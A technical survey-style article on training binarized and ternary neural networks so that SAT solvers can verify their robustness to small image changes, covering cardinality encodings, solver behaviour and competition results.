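# Training binarized neural networks so that SAT solvers can verify them quickly

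## Binarized networks as logical formulas

A binarized neural network (BNN) has neurons that output single bits and weights that are −1 or +1, or also 0 when the network is sparse. Engineers wanted such networks mainly for phones and embedded devices, because one-bit weights take little memory and bitwise operations replace most of the arithmetic. BNNs also suit formal verification, because one can write the network exactly as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. For instance, the solver can either prove that no slight change to a given picture would change the network's answer or find a changed picture that does. Researchers call this exact, or complete, verification.

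Solvers often run out of time on a BNN trained only for accuracy. Several research groups have therefore changed the training and the architecture so that the finished network gives an easier formula, and have measured the resulting loss in accuracy. Their methods all work on the logical form of a single neuron, which follows from how a BNN computes.

### The block and its training

A BNN is a stack of blocks, each of which turns one vector of bits into another in three steps. First comes a linear map: a neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds them up, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Batch normalization then shifts and rescales the sum,

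z = γ(s − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over the training data, and γ and β are numbers that training adjusts. Last comes the sign function, which outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Some authors write the two output values as 1 and 0 instead, which changes nothing of substance. The final block leaves out the sign and gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

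Gradient descent uses derivatives to decide which way to move each weight to lower the error. The sign function makes this difficult because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so no signal gets back to the weights. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) addressed this by keeping a real-valued "latent" copy of every weight during training. The network computes with the signs of the latent weights, but training updates their real values. This lets small updates accumulate, which they could not do in a single bit. For example, a latent weight of 0.03 that decreases by 0.01 per step leaves the network unchanged for three steps and flips its sign on the fourth.

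In place of the missing derivative, they used the straight-through estimator, which treats the sign function as the identity during backpropagation. If q = sign(r) and g is the gradient with respect to q, then the gradient with respect to r is g when |r| ≤ 1 and zero otherwise. Without this cut-off, performance got significantly worse. They also clipped the latent weights to the range from −1 to 1, since a weight of 50 has the same sign as a weight of 0.5 but takes far longer to change sign. *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021) describes how the real-valued weights are discarded after training and only the binary weights are kept. *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) still starts from the same sign function and estimator.

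Most experiments on verifying BNNs use two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour at 32 × 32 pixels, divided into ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Courbariaux and colleagues trained binarized networks that reached test errors of 0.96% on MNIST and 10.15% on CIFAR10, so binarization need not make a classifier inaccurate.

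### One neuron, one constraint

A literal is a Boolean variable or its negation (x or ¬x). A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and". The formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of truth values to its variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

To get from a neuron to this language, write bits as 0 and 1 and collect the batch normalization constants: with k = γ/σ and c = β − γμ/σ, the neuron outputs true exactly when k·s + c ≥ 0. Now look at what each input adds to s. An input with weight +1 adds x. An input with weight −1 adds −x, which equals ¬x − 1. An input with weight 0 adds nothing and drops out. So s is the number of true literals minus m, where m is the number of weights equal to −1. For positive k, dividing by k gives

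y is true ⇔ l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≥ b, with b = ⌈m − c/k⌉,

where each l is either an input or its negation. For negative k the inequality turns round, and the neuron is true when *at most* ⌊m − c/k⌋ literals are true. For k = 0 the output is a constant. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, give the derivation in this form. The rounding loses nothing, as Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out for their own version, because the left side is always a whole number.

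A statement of this kind is a reified cardinality constraint, which makes one output bit true exactly when at least (or at most) b of n literals are true. Here b is the cardinality bound, and n is the neuron's fan-in, the number of inputs with non-zero weight. The integer b replaces all four real numbers of batch normalization.

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, use a neuron with weights [1, −1, 1] as their running example, with γ = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 0.1. Their inputs are −1 or +1, so the neuron fires when

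0.1(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0, that is, when x₀ − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

Changing to 0/1 bits means putting 2x − 1 in place of each x, which gives x₀ − x₁ + x₂ ≥ ½. Replacing −x₁ by ¬x₁ − 1 moves a 1 to the right-hand side: x₀ + ¬x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1½. The left side is a whole number, so the bound rounds up to 2. The output is true exactly when at least 2 of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ are true. (The general formula printed in the 2020 paper subtracts the number of negative weights where it should add it. Taken literally, it would give this neuron a bound of 0.)

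The second neuron in the same example has weights [−1, −1, 1], and its constants give the constraint "at least 0 of ¬x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂". This holds for every input, so the neuron's output is constant and a solver does not need to reason about it.

### What the solver does with it

For the first neuron, with output y, the constraint is short enough to write as six clauses:

- (¬x₀ ∨ x₁ ∨ y), (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ y), (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ y)
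- (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬y), (x₀ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬y), (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬y)

The first row makes y true whenever two of the three literals are true, and the second row makes y false whenever two of them are false. With hundreds of inputs, such a list becomes enormous, so encoders add helper variables, though these also add to the formula's size. Some newer solvers accept the constraint directly instead.

Modern solvers search by conflict-driven clause learning, which alternates between guessing and deducing. Suppose the solver guesses that y is true and then that x₀ is false, a step called branching. The clause (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬y) now has only one literal left that could make it true, so x₁ must be false, and by the next clause x₂ must be true. Deducing these values without another guess is called propagation. If another part of the formula contains the clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), both of its literals are now false, which is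 a conflict. The solver traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it, here y true and x₀ false, and adds the clause (¬y ∨ x₀) to rule out that combination. It then backs up and continues. The search ends with either a complete satisfying assignment or a conflict that depends on no guess, which shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula is easy to solve when each guess triggers a lot of propagation and conflicts come early.

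No known algorithm is quick on every BNN. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, proved the verification problem NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, give a short proof in which single neurons act as logic gates. With inputs of ±1, for example, sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2) is −1 only when all three inputs are −1, so that neuron computes "or". Other neurons compute "and" and "not", and combining them can turn any formula in conjunctive normal form into a BNN. The result concerns the worst case, though, so training may still produce networks that are much easier to verify.

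### The robustness query

The property that almost everyone checks is robustness to small changes in the input. Let x₀ be a test image with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let c now stand for its correct class. Each pixel can change independently by at most the perturbation bound ε, so the allowed images fill a box around x₀. The query is whether the network assigns any image in the box a class other than c.

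The input pixels must first be encoded as Boolean variables. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to the nearest multiple of a step size s (no longer the neuron's sum), so it can take only a few integer levels inside the box, say from p to q. They write the level as p + t₁ + … + t_{q−p}, where the t's are Boolean variables, and add clauses that force the true t's to come first, so that each level has only one representation. The first layer's constraints then count literals, as those of the other layers do.

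For most of the MNIST networks, s is 0.61, slightly more than twice the largest ε tested, 0.3. A pixel perturbed by at most 0.3 stays within an interval of width 0.6, which can contain at most one rounding threshold. Each pixel therefore has at most two possible levels and needs at most one Boolean variable. A pure black pixel can rise only to 0.3, and the first threshold is at 0.305, so the rounded value of a black background pixel cannot change. Part of these networks' robustness therefore comes from the coarse rounding of the input and does not depend on the weights.

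The attack goal is for some class i other than c to score higher than c in the last layer. Each comparison of two scores becomes one more reified cardinality constraint, provided that all classes share the same batch normalization scale. Jia and Rinard impose a shared scale on the last layer, which does not appear to reduce accuracy. A small CIFAR10 network reached 55.22% test accuracy with the shared scale and 54.74% without it.

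The complete query joins three parts with "and": the constraints of all the neurons, the box, and the attack goal. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, its input bits encode an image inside the box that the network misclassifies. If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, no such image exists, so no attack can succeed within that ε. The solver may also run out of time without finding either answer. A proof covers one test image and one ε, so measuring a network means running the solver thousands of times. The same method can check other properties, such as whether two networks give the same output for every input, and can use other kinds of box. For example, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of input bits that may flip.

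Three accuracy figures recur in this literature. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that uses the gradient to change the image in steps that increase the network's error, moving the image back into the box of allowed changes whenever a step takes it out. Verifiable accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a solver has proved that no allowed change can alter the answer.

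PGD accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, and can be far above it, because PGD can miss attacks that exist. Jia and Rinard trained a small convolutional network (one that slides the same few weights across the whole image) on MNIST for ε = 0.3. It had a natural accuracy of 94.31%, a PGD accuracy of 80.70% and a verifiable accuracy of 66.42%. The solver finished on every image, so it found successful attacks that PGD missed for about 1,400 of the 10,000 test images.

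### Origins, and why bits make the proofs exact

Two groups developed this approach independently and published it by 2018. Narodytska and colleagues gave what they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. They tested it on MNIST with a network of four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100, that classified 95.7% of test images correctly. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the solver reached an answer within 300 seconds for 180 of 200 images. On a harder version of MNIST with photographs behind the digits, it reached an answer for 191 of 200 images when pixels could change by one grey level, but for only 104 when they could change by five.

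Cheng and colleagues, who came from hardware verification, treated the network as a circuit that compares the input bits with the weight bits, counts the matches, and checks the count against a threshold. They asked, among other things, whether any image could score highly as two different traffic signs at once. To answer this for a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, they had to let neurons in the same layer share parts of their counting, because otherwise the solver ran out of memory.

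Verifiers for ordinary, real-valued networks existed by then, but rounding can invalidate their guarantees. Computers store real numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to argue that a proof about the idealized network need not hold for the network that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the SoftSign function, which never decreases in theory, does decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

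Attackers can exploit rounding error in a verified network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed test images until a complete verifier for real-valued networks could only just prove robustness. They then searched near those images for ones where rounding error changed the network's classification. In 82 of 320 attempts, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out.

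A BNN avoids rounding errors in its sums because they are small whole numbers, which a computer adds exactly in any order. Only the raw pixels and the batch normalization constants are real numbers. The proof therefore holds for a deployed network that rounds its pixels in the same way and uses the same integer bounds as the formula. An implementation that recomputes the normalization in floating point could still get the wrong sign when the result is close to zero.

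The solver itself can still have errors. Yang and colleagues built a solver that writes out each proof of unsatisfiability for a separate program to check, and they found a bug in their own solver in the process.

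## Why trained binarized networks are slow to verify

Training a BNN for accuracy alone does not keep its formula short or easy to reason about. The formula's length depends mainly on each neuron's fan-in n and cardinality bound b, and ordinary training tends to leave both large.

### Turning a count into clauses

Without helper variables, encoding a neuron that fires when at least 2 of 3 literals are true takes six clauses, but encoding one that fires when at least 392 of 784 are true would take more than 10²³⁴.

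Encoders therefore count step by step. In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues used the sequential counter, which Carsten Sinz had described in 2005. It reads the literals in a fixed order, l₁ to lₙ, and adds a helper variable r(i, j) that means "at least j of the first i literals are true". Each helper variable follows from earlier ones:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

The count has reached j after i literals if it had already reached j before, or if it stood at j − 1 or more and the new literal is true. The last variable, r(n, b), equals the neuron's output. Take the neuron that needs at least 2 of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂, and suppose that all three inputs are true:

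| Literal read | At least 1 true so far | At least 2 true so far |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ (true) | true | false |
| ¬x₁ (false) | true | false |
| x₂ (true) | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the output, which is true. In conjunctive normal form, a typical entry of such a table takes four clauses:

- (¬r(i−1, j) ∨ r(i, j))
- (¬lᵢ ∨ ¬r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i, j))
- (lᵢ ∨ r(i−1, j) ∨ ¬r(i, j))
- (r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i−1, j) ∨ ¬r(i, j))

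The table has n rows and b columns, so it needs on the order of n × b helper variables. A neuron with 784 inputs and a bound of 392 needs about 307,000 helper variables and 1.2 million clauses, while one with 60 inputs and a bound of 5 needs only about 300 helper variables. Zero weights reduce n, and other changes to training reduce b.

Very high bounds have encodings as small as those of very low ones. "At least 700 of 784 are true" fails exactly when at least 85 of the negated literals are true, so an encoder can count to 85 and negate the result. The largest encodings are for bounds near n/2, which is where ordinary training tends to put them. Batch normalization subtracts the average sum, so a neuron whose β is close to zero fires when its count of true literals is above average. When positive and negative weights are about equally common, that average is usually near n/2.

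The cost of a whole network follows by addition. In their 2020 study of SAT-friendly architectures, Narodytska and colleagues used networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs, which makes 623,000 weights. If every bound were half of the fan-in, the hidden layers would need these numbers of helper variables:

| Hidden layer | Neurons | Fan-in | Per neuron | Whole layer |
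|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 784 | 307,328 | 153.7 million |
| 2 | 300 | 500 | 125,000 | 37.5 million |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 45,000 | 9.0 million |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 2.0 million |

The figure for the first layer is too high for most robustness queries. These networks turn each pixel into one bit before the first layer, and a small ε leaves most of those bits constant, so the constant bits drop out of the count. By the same arithmetic, the first layer of the smaller network from 2018 would need 61 million helper variables, and its other hidden layers would need 3 million. But the formulas that Narodytska and colleagues generated averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses.

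Excluding the first layer, the 2020 network still needs about 48 million helper variables. This is about 16 times as many as the 2018 network needs, although the 2020 network has only about three times as many weights. When b grows in proportion to n, the encoding of one neuron grows with the square of n. Doubling the width of every layer also doubles the number of neurons, so the formula becomes eight times as long while the number of weights only quadruples.

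### Neuron, block and network

Besides length, the amount of propagation matters. Narodytska and colleagues examined both in BNN formulas at the level of the single neuron, the block and the whole network.

An ordinary BNN has no zero weights, so each neuron in a fully connected layer reads every output of the previous layer, and each neuron in a convolutional layer reads as many inputs as its filter has weights. These dense weights make the counters in the SAT encoding long. Single neurons are also hard for the solver because the encoding makes each output bit equivalent to the count reaching a threshold.

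Suppose a neuron's output y is true exactly when at least 2 of ¬x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ are true, and the solver has just set x₀ to true, making ¬x₀ false. The formula only links the count of true literals to y, which has no value yet, so all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ remain possible, one with y true and three with y false. The solver can deduce nothing and has to guess again. If the formula instead required at least 2 true literals, the solver could conclude at once that x₁ is false and x₂ is true.

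The same problem grows with n and b. Propagation from the inputs fixes the output only after b literals have become true or n − b + 1 have become false. For 784 inputs and a bound of 392, that takes at least 392 known inputs, and nearly all 784 if true and false literals turn up equally often. With 60 inputs and a bound of 5, five true literals are enough. Setting the output first helps little, because even if the 784-input neuron is set to true, the solver can deduce the remaining inputs only once 392 of the literals are false. Almost every constraint in a BNN formula has this form, so the solver makes many guesses before it reaches a conflict.

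Within a block, all neurons in a layer count over the same input bits, so they may be able to share some of the work. For instance, if one neuron compares x₀ − x₁ + x₂ with a threshold and another compares −x₀ − x₁ + x₂, one counter could compute the partial sum −x₁ + x₂ for both. How much they can share depends on the signs of the weights, and ordinary training imposes no pattern on those signs. Two rows of weights with random signs match on about half of their inputs, but ten rows all match on only about one input in 512. Narodytska and colleagues therefore expected little sharing in a standard BNN. The factoring method that Cheng and colleagues used in 2017 exploits whatever overlap the trained weights happen to have.

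The network's blocks connect only through the neurons' output bits. The 2020 network has 1,100 of these in its hidden layers, compared with tens of millions of helper variables inside the counters. The network part of the formula is satisfiable on its own, because every input has some output. Contradictions arise mainly from the box of allowed images at the input and the attack goal at the output. A sensible search would start at one end of the network and work towards the other, but a general-purpose SAT solver has no information about which variables belong to which layer and may jump between them.

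One way to direct the solver's search is to split the formula in two, as Narodytska and colleagues did in 2018. Their procedure first finds an image in the box and the first block's output bits for it. It then checks whether the remaining blocks can turn those bits into a wrong answer. If they cannot, the solver extracts the subset of bits responsible, forbids that combination and searches the first block's half of the formula for another candidate.

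This made solved cases faster but did not always increase the number solved. On plain MNIST with changes of one grey level, the average time per solved image fell from 77 to 34 seconds, but the number solved within 300 seconds also fell, from 180 to 171 out of 200. On rotated digits, the number solved rose from 179 to 197. On digits with photographs behind them and changes of up to five grey levels, it rose from 104 to 116, leaving 84 undecided. In 2020, the authors knew of no solver designed to use both decomposition and directed search.

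### When ordinary networks met the limits

The 2020 experiments included ordinarily trained networks as a baseline for the SAT-friendly ones. Narodytska and colleagues trained the 623,000-weight architecture on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and on the digits with photographic backgrounds. The test accuracies were 96.5%, 82.1% and 74.3%, respectively. They took 100 queries for each dataset at each of several values of ε between 1 and 20 grey levels. Each query was a search for a misclassified image in the box. They stopped writing a formula when it took more than 10 GB of memory, and they gave the solver 100 seconds.

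The ordinary networks exceeded the limits on more than 70% of the queries for each of the three datasets, so the authors left them out of their plots. According to the discussion of the results, none of the queries were solved. Most failures came from exceeding the memory limit, in many cases before the solver started. This is consistent with the calculation above, since 48 million helper variables imply nearly 200 million clauses.

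Formula length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CPLEX also could not solve most of the same queries for the ordinary networks. CPLEX is an integer programming solver that works with the counting inequalities directly, so it needs no sequential counters.

### Traffic signs

The hidden layers in those experiments were all fully connected, and the images were small and greyscale. Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) took on a harder task in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*. They designed BNNs for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of colour photographs in 43 classes. They argued that a model needs convolutional layers to be reasonably accurate on this task, which increase the number of parameters.

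In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), the same authors turned three such networks into a public verification benchmark. None of the three has zero weights:

| Input size (pixels) | Accuracy on German signs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 96.45% | 1,775,264 |
| 48 × 48 | 95.28% | 905,120 |
| 30 × 30 | 81.54% | 1,005,584 |

For each network, they drew three test images and allowed every colour value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels out of 255. This gave 45 queries, each with a 480-second time limit. They entered the benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verification tools attempt the same queries on hardware of equal cost. According to the organizers, no tool from the 2022 competition could have handled the benchmark.

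In 2023, four of the seven tools gave answers. Every correct answer was a counterexample, so no tool proved any network robust around any image. α,β-CROWN, which computes a range for each neuron's value and splits the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide, found 39 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 31, Marabou 18 and PyRAT 7. Each of the four also received between one and four penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

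The benchmark also appears in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), but after three more years of development the tools had still not produced a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, 22 from a newer tool called Vibecheck and one from PyRAT, this time without penalties. The organizers had tightened the rules for accepting a counterexample, so the drop from 39 to 36 need not mean that α,β-CROWN got worse.

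The lack of proofs is partly explained by the fragility of these networks. Only 27 of the 45 queries allowed changes of five levels or more, so at least nine of the 36 counterexamples changed no colour value by more than three levels. If none of the chosen images were robust even to a change of one level, zero proofs would be the correct result. The best tool in 2026 found neither a counterexample nor a proof for nine queries after eight minutes, which is clearer evidence that these networks are hard to verify.

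Size alone does not explain this. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, a real-valued network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let only one pixel change. The leading tools do not use the SAT encoding, so their results are little evidence about sequential counters, but they do show that a BNN trained for accuracy can be hard for other kinds of verifier too.

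### The worst case

Verifying BNNs is NP-complete in general, but the difficulty depends on the query as well as the network. Goyal and Dutta compared two ways of covering part of an image with a rectangle, one of which lets every covered pixel take any value independently. If that rectangle covers the whole image and the first layer turns each pixel into a bit, finding a misclassified image can encode any SAT problem, so this query is NP-complete.

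In the other, all covered pixels share one grey value c, which makes the query easy. Each sum in the first layer is then a linear function of c, so each first-layer neuron changes its output at most once as c increases. With 500 such neurons, the possible values of c fall into at most 501 intervals, and the network's output is constant within each. Running the network once per interval therefore answers the query for that position of the rectangle, however dense the weights are. This shortcut does not apply to the usual robustness query, because that query lets every pixel change independently.

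Zero weights and low bounds do not remove the worst case for verification. In the proof by Goyal and Dutta, a clause of three literals becomes a neuron with fan-in 3 and bound 1, which is about as small as a useful neuron can be. Only the last neuron is wide. Its inputs are all m clause neurons, and it outputs true only if all of them are true, so its fan-in and bound both equal m.

A tree of small neurons can replace the single neuron that requires every clause to be true. Each neuron in the tree reads two bits and requires both to be true, so 1,024 clauses need ten further layers with 1,023 neurons in total. The resulting network has fan-in of at most 3 and bounds of at most 2, yet verifying such networks is still NP-complete. Sparsity and low bounds therefore do not guarantee fast verification in the worst case, and only experiments on trained networks can show how much they help.

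## Ternary weights

The most direct way to lower a neuron's fan-in is to let training set some of its weights to zero. Narodytska and colleagues did this in 2020 by changing how the network computes its outputs during training. An ordinary BNN uses the sign of each latent weight w. Their networks instead use

a = sign(w) if |w| ≥ T, and a = 0 otherwise,

where T is a fixed threshold. The resulting weights are ternary, meaning −1, 0 or +1.

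If T is 0.03 and a neuron has the latent weights 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01, the ordinary rule gives [1, −1, 1]. With the batch normalization constants of the earlier example, the neuron then fires when at least 2 of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ are true. The ternary rule gives [1, 0, 0]. With the same constants and inputs of ±1, the neuron now fires when 0.1(x₀ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0, which holds only for x₀ = +1, so its output y equals x₀. The encoding shrinks from six clauses to two, (¬x₀ ∨ y) and (x₀ ∨ ¬y), and once either bit is fixed, the solver can deduce the other.

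The new neuron computes a different function, though. When x₀ and x₁ are true and x₂ is false, the old neuron outputs false and the new one outputs true. Zeroing small weights in a finished BNN could therefore ruin its accuracy, so the network trains with the zeros in place, which lets the remaining weights adjust. Training also keeps updating the latent weight behind each zero, and the connection comes back if, for example, −0.02 changes to −0.03.

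### Choosing the threshold

Ternary weights were originally a compression method. *Ternary weight networks* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2016) chose the threshold that kept the ternary weights, multiplied by a scaling factor, as close as possible to the real-valued ones. Its networks were clearly more accurate than binary ones on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. *Trained Ternary Quantization* (2016) replaced the optimization with two simpler rules. One sets each layer's threshold to a fixed fraction of its largest weight, such as 5%, and the other keeps the share of zeros the same in every layer.

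Narodytska and colleagues used one T for the whole network. They relied on an earlier observation that latent weights tend to gather around −1, 0 and 1, in which case few weights lie near a threshold between the groups. Narodytska, in *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, a talk at the University of Waterloo in August 2019, gave the procedure in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary BNN.
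2. Look at the distribution of the absolute values of its latent weights.
3. Pick a percentile of that distribution as T.
4. Train a ternary BNN with this T.

The talk gave the 40th and 60th percentiles as examples. In the published experiments, the group used the 60% to 80% quantile, depending on the dataset and the accuracy of the resulting network. This gave a T of 0.04 for MNIST and 0.03 for Fashion-MNIST and the digits with photographic backgrounds. The starting weights came from a full-precision (real-valued) network the group had already trained.

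A quantile of 60% to 80% would leave 20% to 40% of the weights non-zero, but the finished ternary networks kept only 5% to 7%. Many more weights must have ended up below T than in the ordinary BNN, either because ternary training moved them there or because the weights from the full-precision network were already smaller.

Some of the networks were also trained with an L1 penalty, which adds λ·Σ|w| to the error that training minimizes. In plain gradient descent, this moves every latent weight towards zero by the same amount at each step, so a weight stays above T only if the gradient from the data keeps pushing it back. Combined with the threshold, the penalty produces additional zeros. It would remove nothing from an ordinary BNN, where a latent weight of 0.0001 still counts as +1.

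### Comparing scores in the output layer

In the hidden layers, each neuron compares one sum with a constant, so an input with weight zero simply drops out. The output layer needs more care because the attack goal compares two sums. Class i scores at least as high as class j when

Σ (cᵢₜ − cⱼₜ)·xₜ ≥ a constant,

where cᵢₜ is the weight from bit xₜ to class i. If all weights are −1 or +1, every difference is 0, 2 or −2, and dividing by 2 leaves an ordinary count of literals. Ternary weights can also differ by 1, and then the division would leave halves.

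Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two bits and two classes. One class has weights [1, 0] and an added constant of 0.5, and the other has weights [−1, −1] and a constant of −0.1. For inputs of ±1, the first class wins when

x₀ + 0.5 ≥ −x₀ − x₁ − 0.1.

In 0/1 bits this becomes 2x₀ + x₁ ≥ 1.2, and the bound rounds up to 2. A cardinality constraint cannot count x₀ twice, so they add a new variable x₀′, force it to equal x₀, and require at least 2 of x₀, x₀′ and x₁ to be true. Jia and Rinard also duplicate the literal when a coefficient is 2. This enlarges the formula only slightly, since ten classes form only 45 pairs, while the hidden layers of the 2020 network have 1,100 neurons.

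### Results on three datasets

Narodytska and colleagues tried ternary training on the 784-500-300-200-100-10 network whose ordinary version had exceeded the memory and time limits. They kept the queries and the 100-second limit, and used the SAT solver Glucose. The table gives average formula sizes for ε = 5.

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
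| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – |
| MNIST | Ternary | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| MNIST | Ternary + L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 82.1% | 623,000 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ternary | 84.1% | 37,000 | 34,000 | 116,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ternary + L1 | 83.7% | 35,000 | 34,000 | 115,000 |
| MNIST with backgrounds | Ordinary | 74.3% | 623,000 | – | – |
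| MNIST with backgrounds | Ternary | 78.2% | 41,000 | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| MNIST with backgrounds | Ternary + L1 | 78.4% | 36,000 | 17,000 | 53,000 |

Removing about 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and raised it on the other two datasets. A likely reason for the gains is that a neuron with only ±1 weights has to use every pixel, including background unrelated to the digit, whereas a ternary neuron can give those pixels zero weight. In the talk, Narodytska reported a similar gain for a smaller network on the same background images, from 73.0% with 200,000 weights to 75.2% with 26,000.

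The formulas shrank by a much larger factor than the number of weights did. On MNIST, the average fan-in fell from about 560 to 29, a factor of nearly 20. If bounds fall in proportion to fan-in, the number of helper variables falls by the square of that factor, so the roughly 48 million variables estimated for the ordinary network (excluding its first layer) would drop to about 130,000. The actual formulas had 63,000 variables, within about a factor of two of this estimate.

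The number of weights predicts formula length poorly across datasets, though. The ternary network for background images kept more weights than the one for plain MNIST, yet its formulas had less than half as many variables. The length also depends on the bounds, on how the remaining weights are spread over the neurons, and on how many input bits can change within the box. The L1 penalty lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it cut the number of variables by a factor of eight on MNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST.

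For the sparse networks, including versions trained further to stabilize neurons, Glucose solved at least 95% of the queries in all but one case. The L1 penalty made solving much faster on MNIST and slightly faster on the other two datasets. For the MNIST network with the penalty, the solver found a misclassified image within ε = 5 for only 13 of the 100 test images, so most of the other queries probably ended in a proof of robustness. The perturbations were fairly small, however. Even 20 grey levels is only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Jia and Rinard later tested MNIST networks with perturbations up to 0.3.

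### What the 10 to 20 times speedup compares

Narodytska and colleagues put their overall speedup at 10 to 20 times. The solver never finished on the ordinary version of the network, so they used earlier published work as the baseline. For robustness queries, the baseline was the 2018 experiments of Narodytska and colleagues, in which solved queries took an average of 77 to 80 seconds on plain MNIST and 18 to 49 seconds on MNIST with background images.

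The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for the ratio to measure the effect of zero weights. For example, the 2018 search first changed only the half of the pixels that most influenced the output, then tried the whole image if that failed. The claimed speedup also covers the stabilized networks, and stabilization alone made solving 3 to 6 times faster. But the 2020 architecture started with three times as many weights as the 2018 one, so the ratio may understate the gain for networks of equal size. The change from no solved queries to nearly all of them is better evidence that ternary weights help, because the architecture and limits stayed the same.

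### Tuning, and where the zeros go

Jia and Rinard found two drawbacks when they applied the method to convolutional networks. One is that T and the penalty's strength have to be tuned together. The penalty controls how far the latent weights shrink, and T controls how small a weight must be to count as zero. Changing either affects both sparsity and accuracy, and every combination needs a new training run.

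Their experiments with a small convolutional network on MNIST illustrate the problem. They used adversarial training with ε = 0.3, in which the network learns from images that PGD has altered. They then checked 40 test images with MiniSatCS, their own solver, which handles cardinality constraints directly.

| Penalty on the weights | Zero weights | Test accuracy | Mean solve time | Median solve time |
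|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 94.72% | 187 s | 0.105 s |
| Stronger | 93% | 89.53% | 0.005 s | 0.002 s |

By the median, the stronger penalty made solving about 50 times faster but lowered accuracy by five points. The means differ by a factor of 37,000, mostly because two images that reached the one-hour limit account for about 180 seconds of the larger mean, 187 seconds. Sparsity by itself need not reduce accuracy that much. When Jia and Rinard let training choose which weights to remove independently of their signs, the same architecture reached 94.31% accuracy with 94% of its weights at zero.

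They suspect that the threshold hinders training. With T = 0.04, a weight changing from −1 to +1 has to move from −0.04 to +0.04, and the connection is missing the whole time. *Soft Threshold Ternary Networks* (2022) also criticizes the hard threshold as an extra constraint on the network, though not in the context of verification.

The other drawback is that the zeros are concentrated in the fully connected layers, where each one removes a literal from only one constraint. In one ternary MNIST network, 80% of all weights were zero but only 16% of those in the first convolutional layer. A zero in a convolutional layer can remove many more literals because the same weight is used at many positions. The first layer of Jia and Rinard's small network applies each filter at 14 × 14 positions, so a single non-zero weight adds a literal to as many as 196 constraints.

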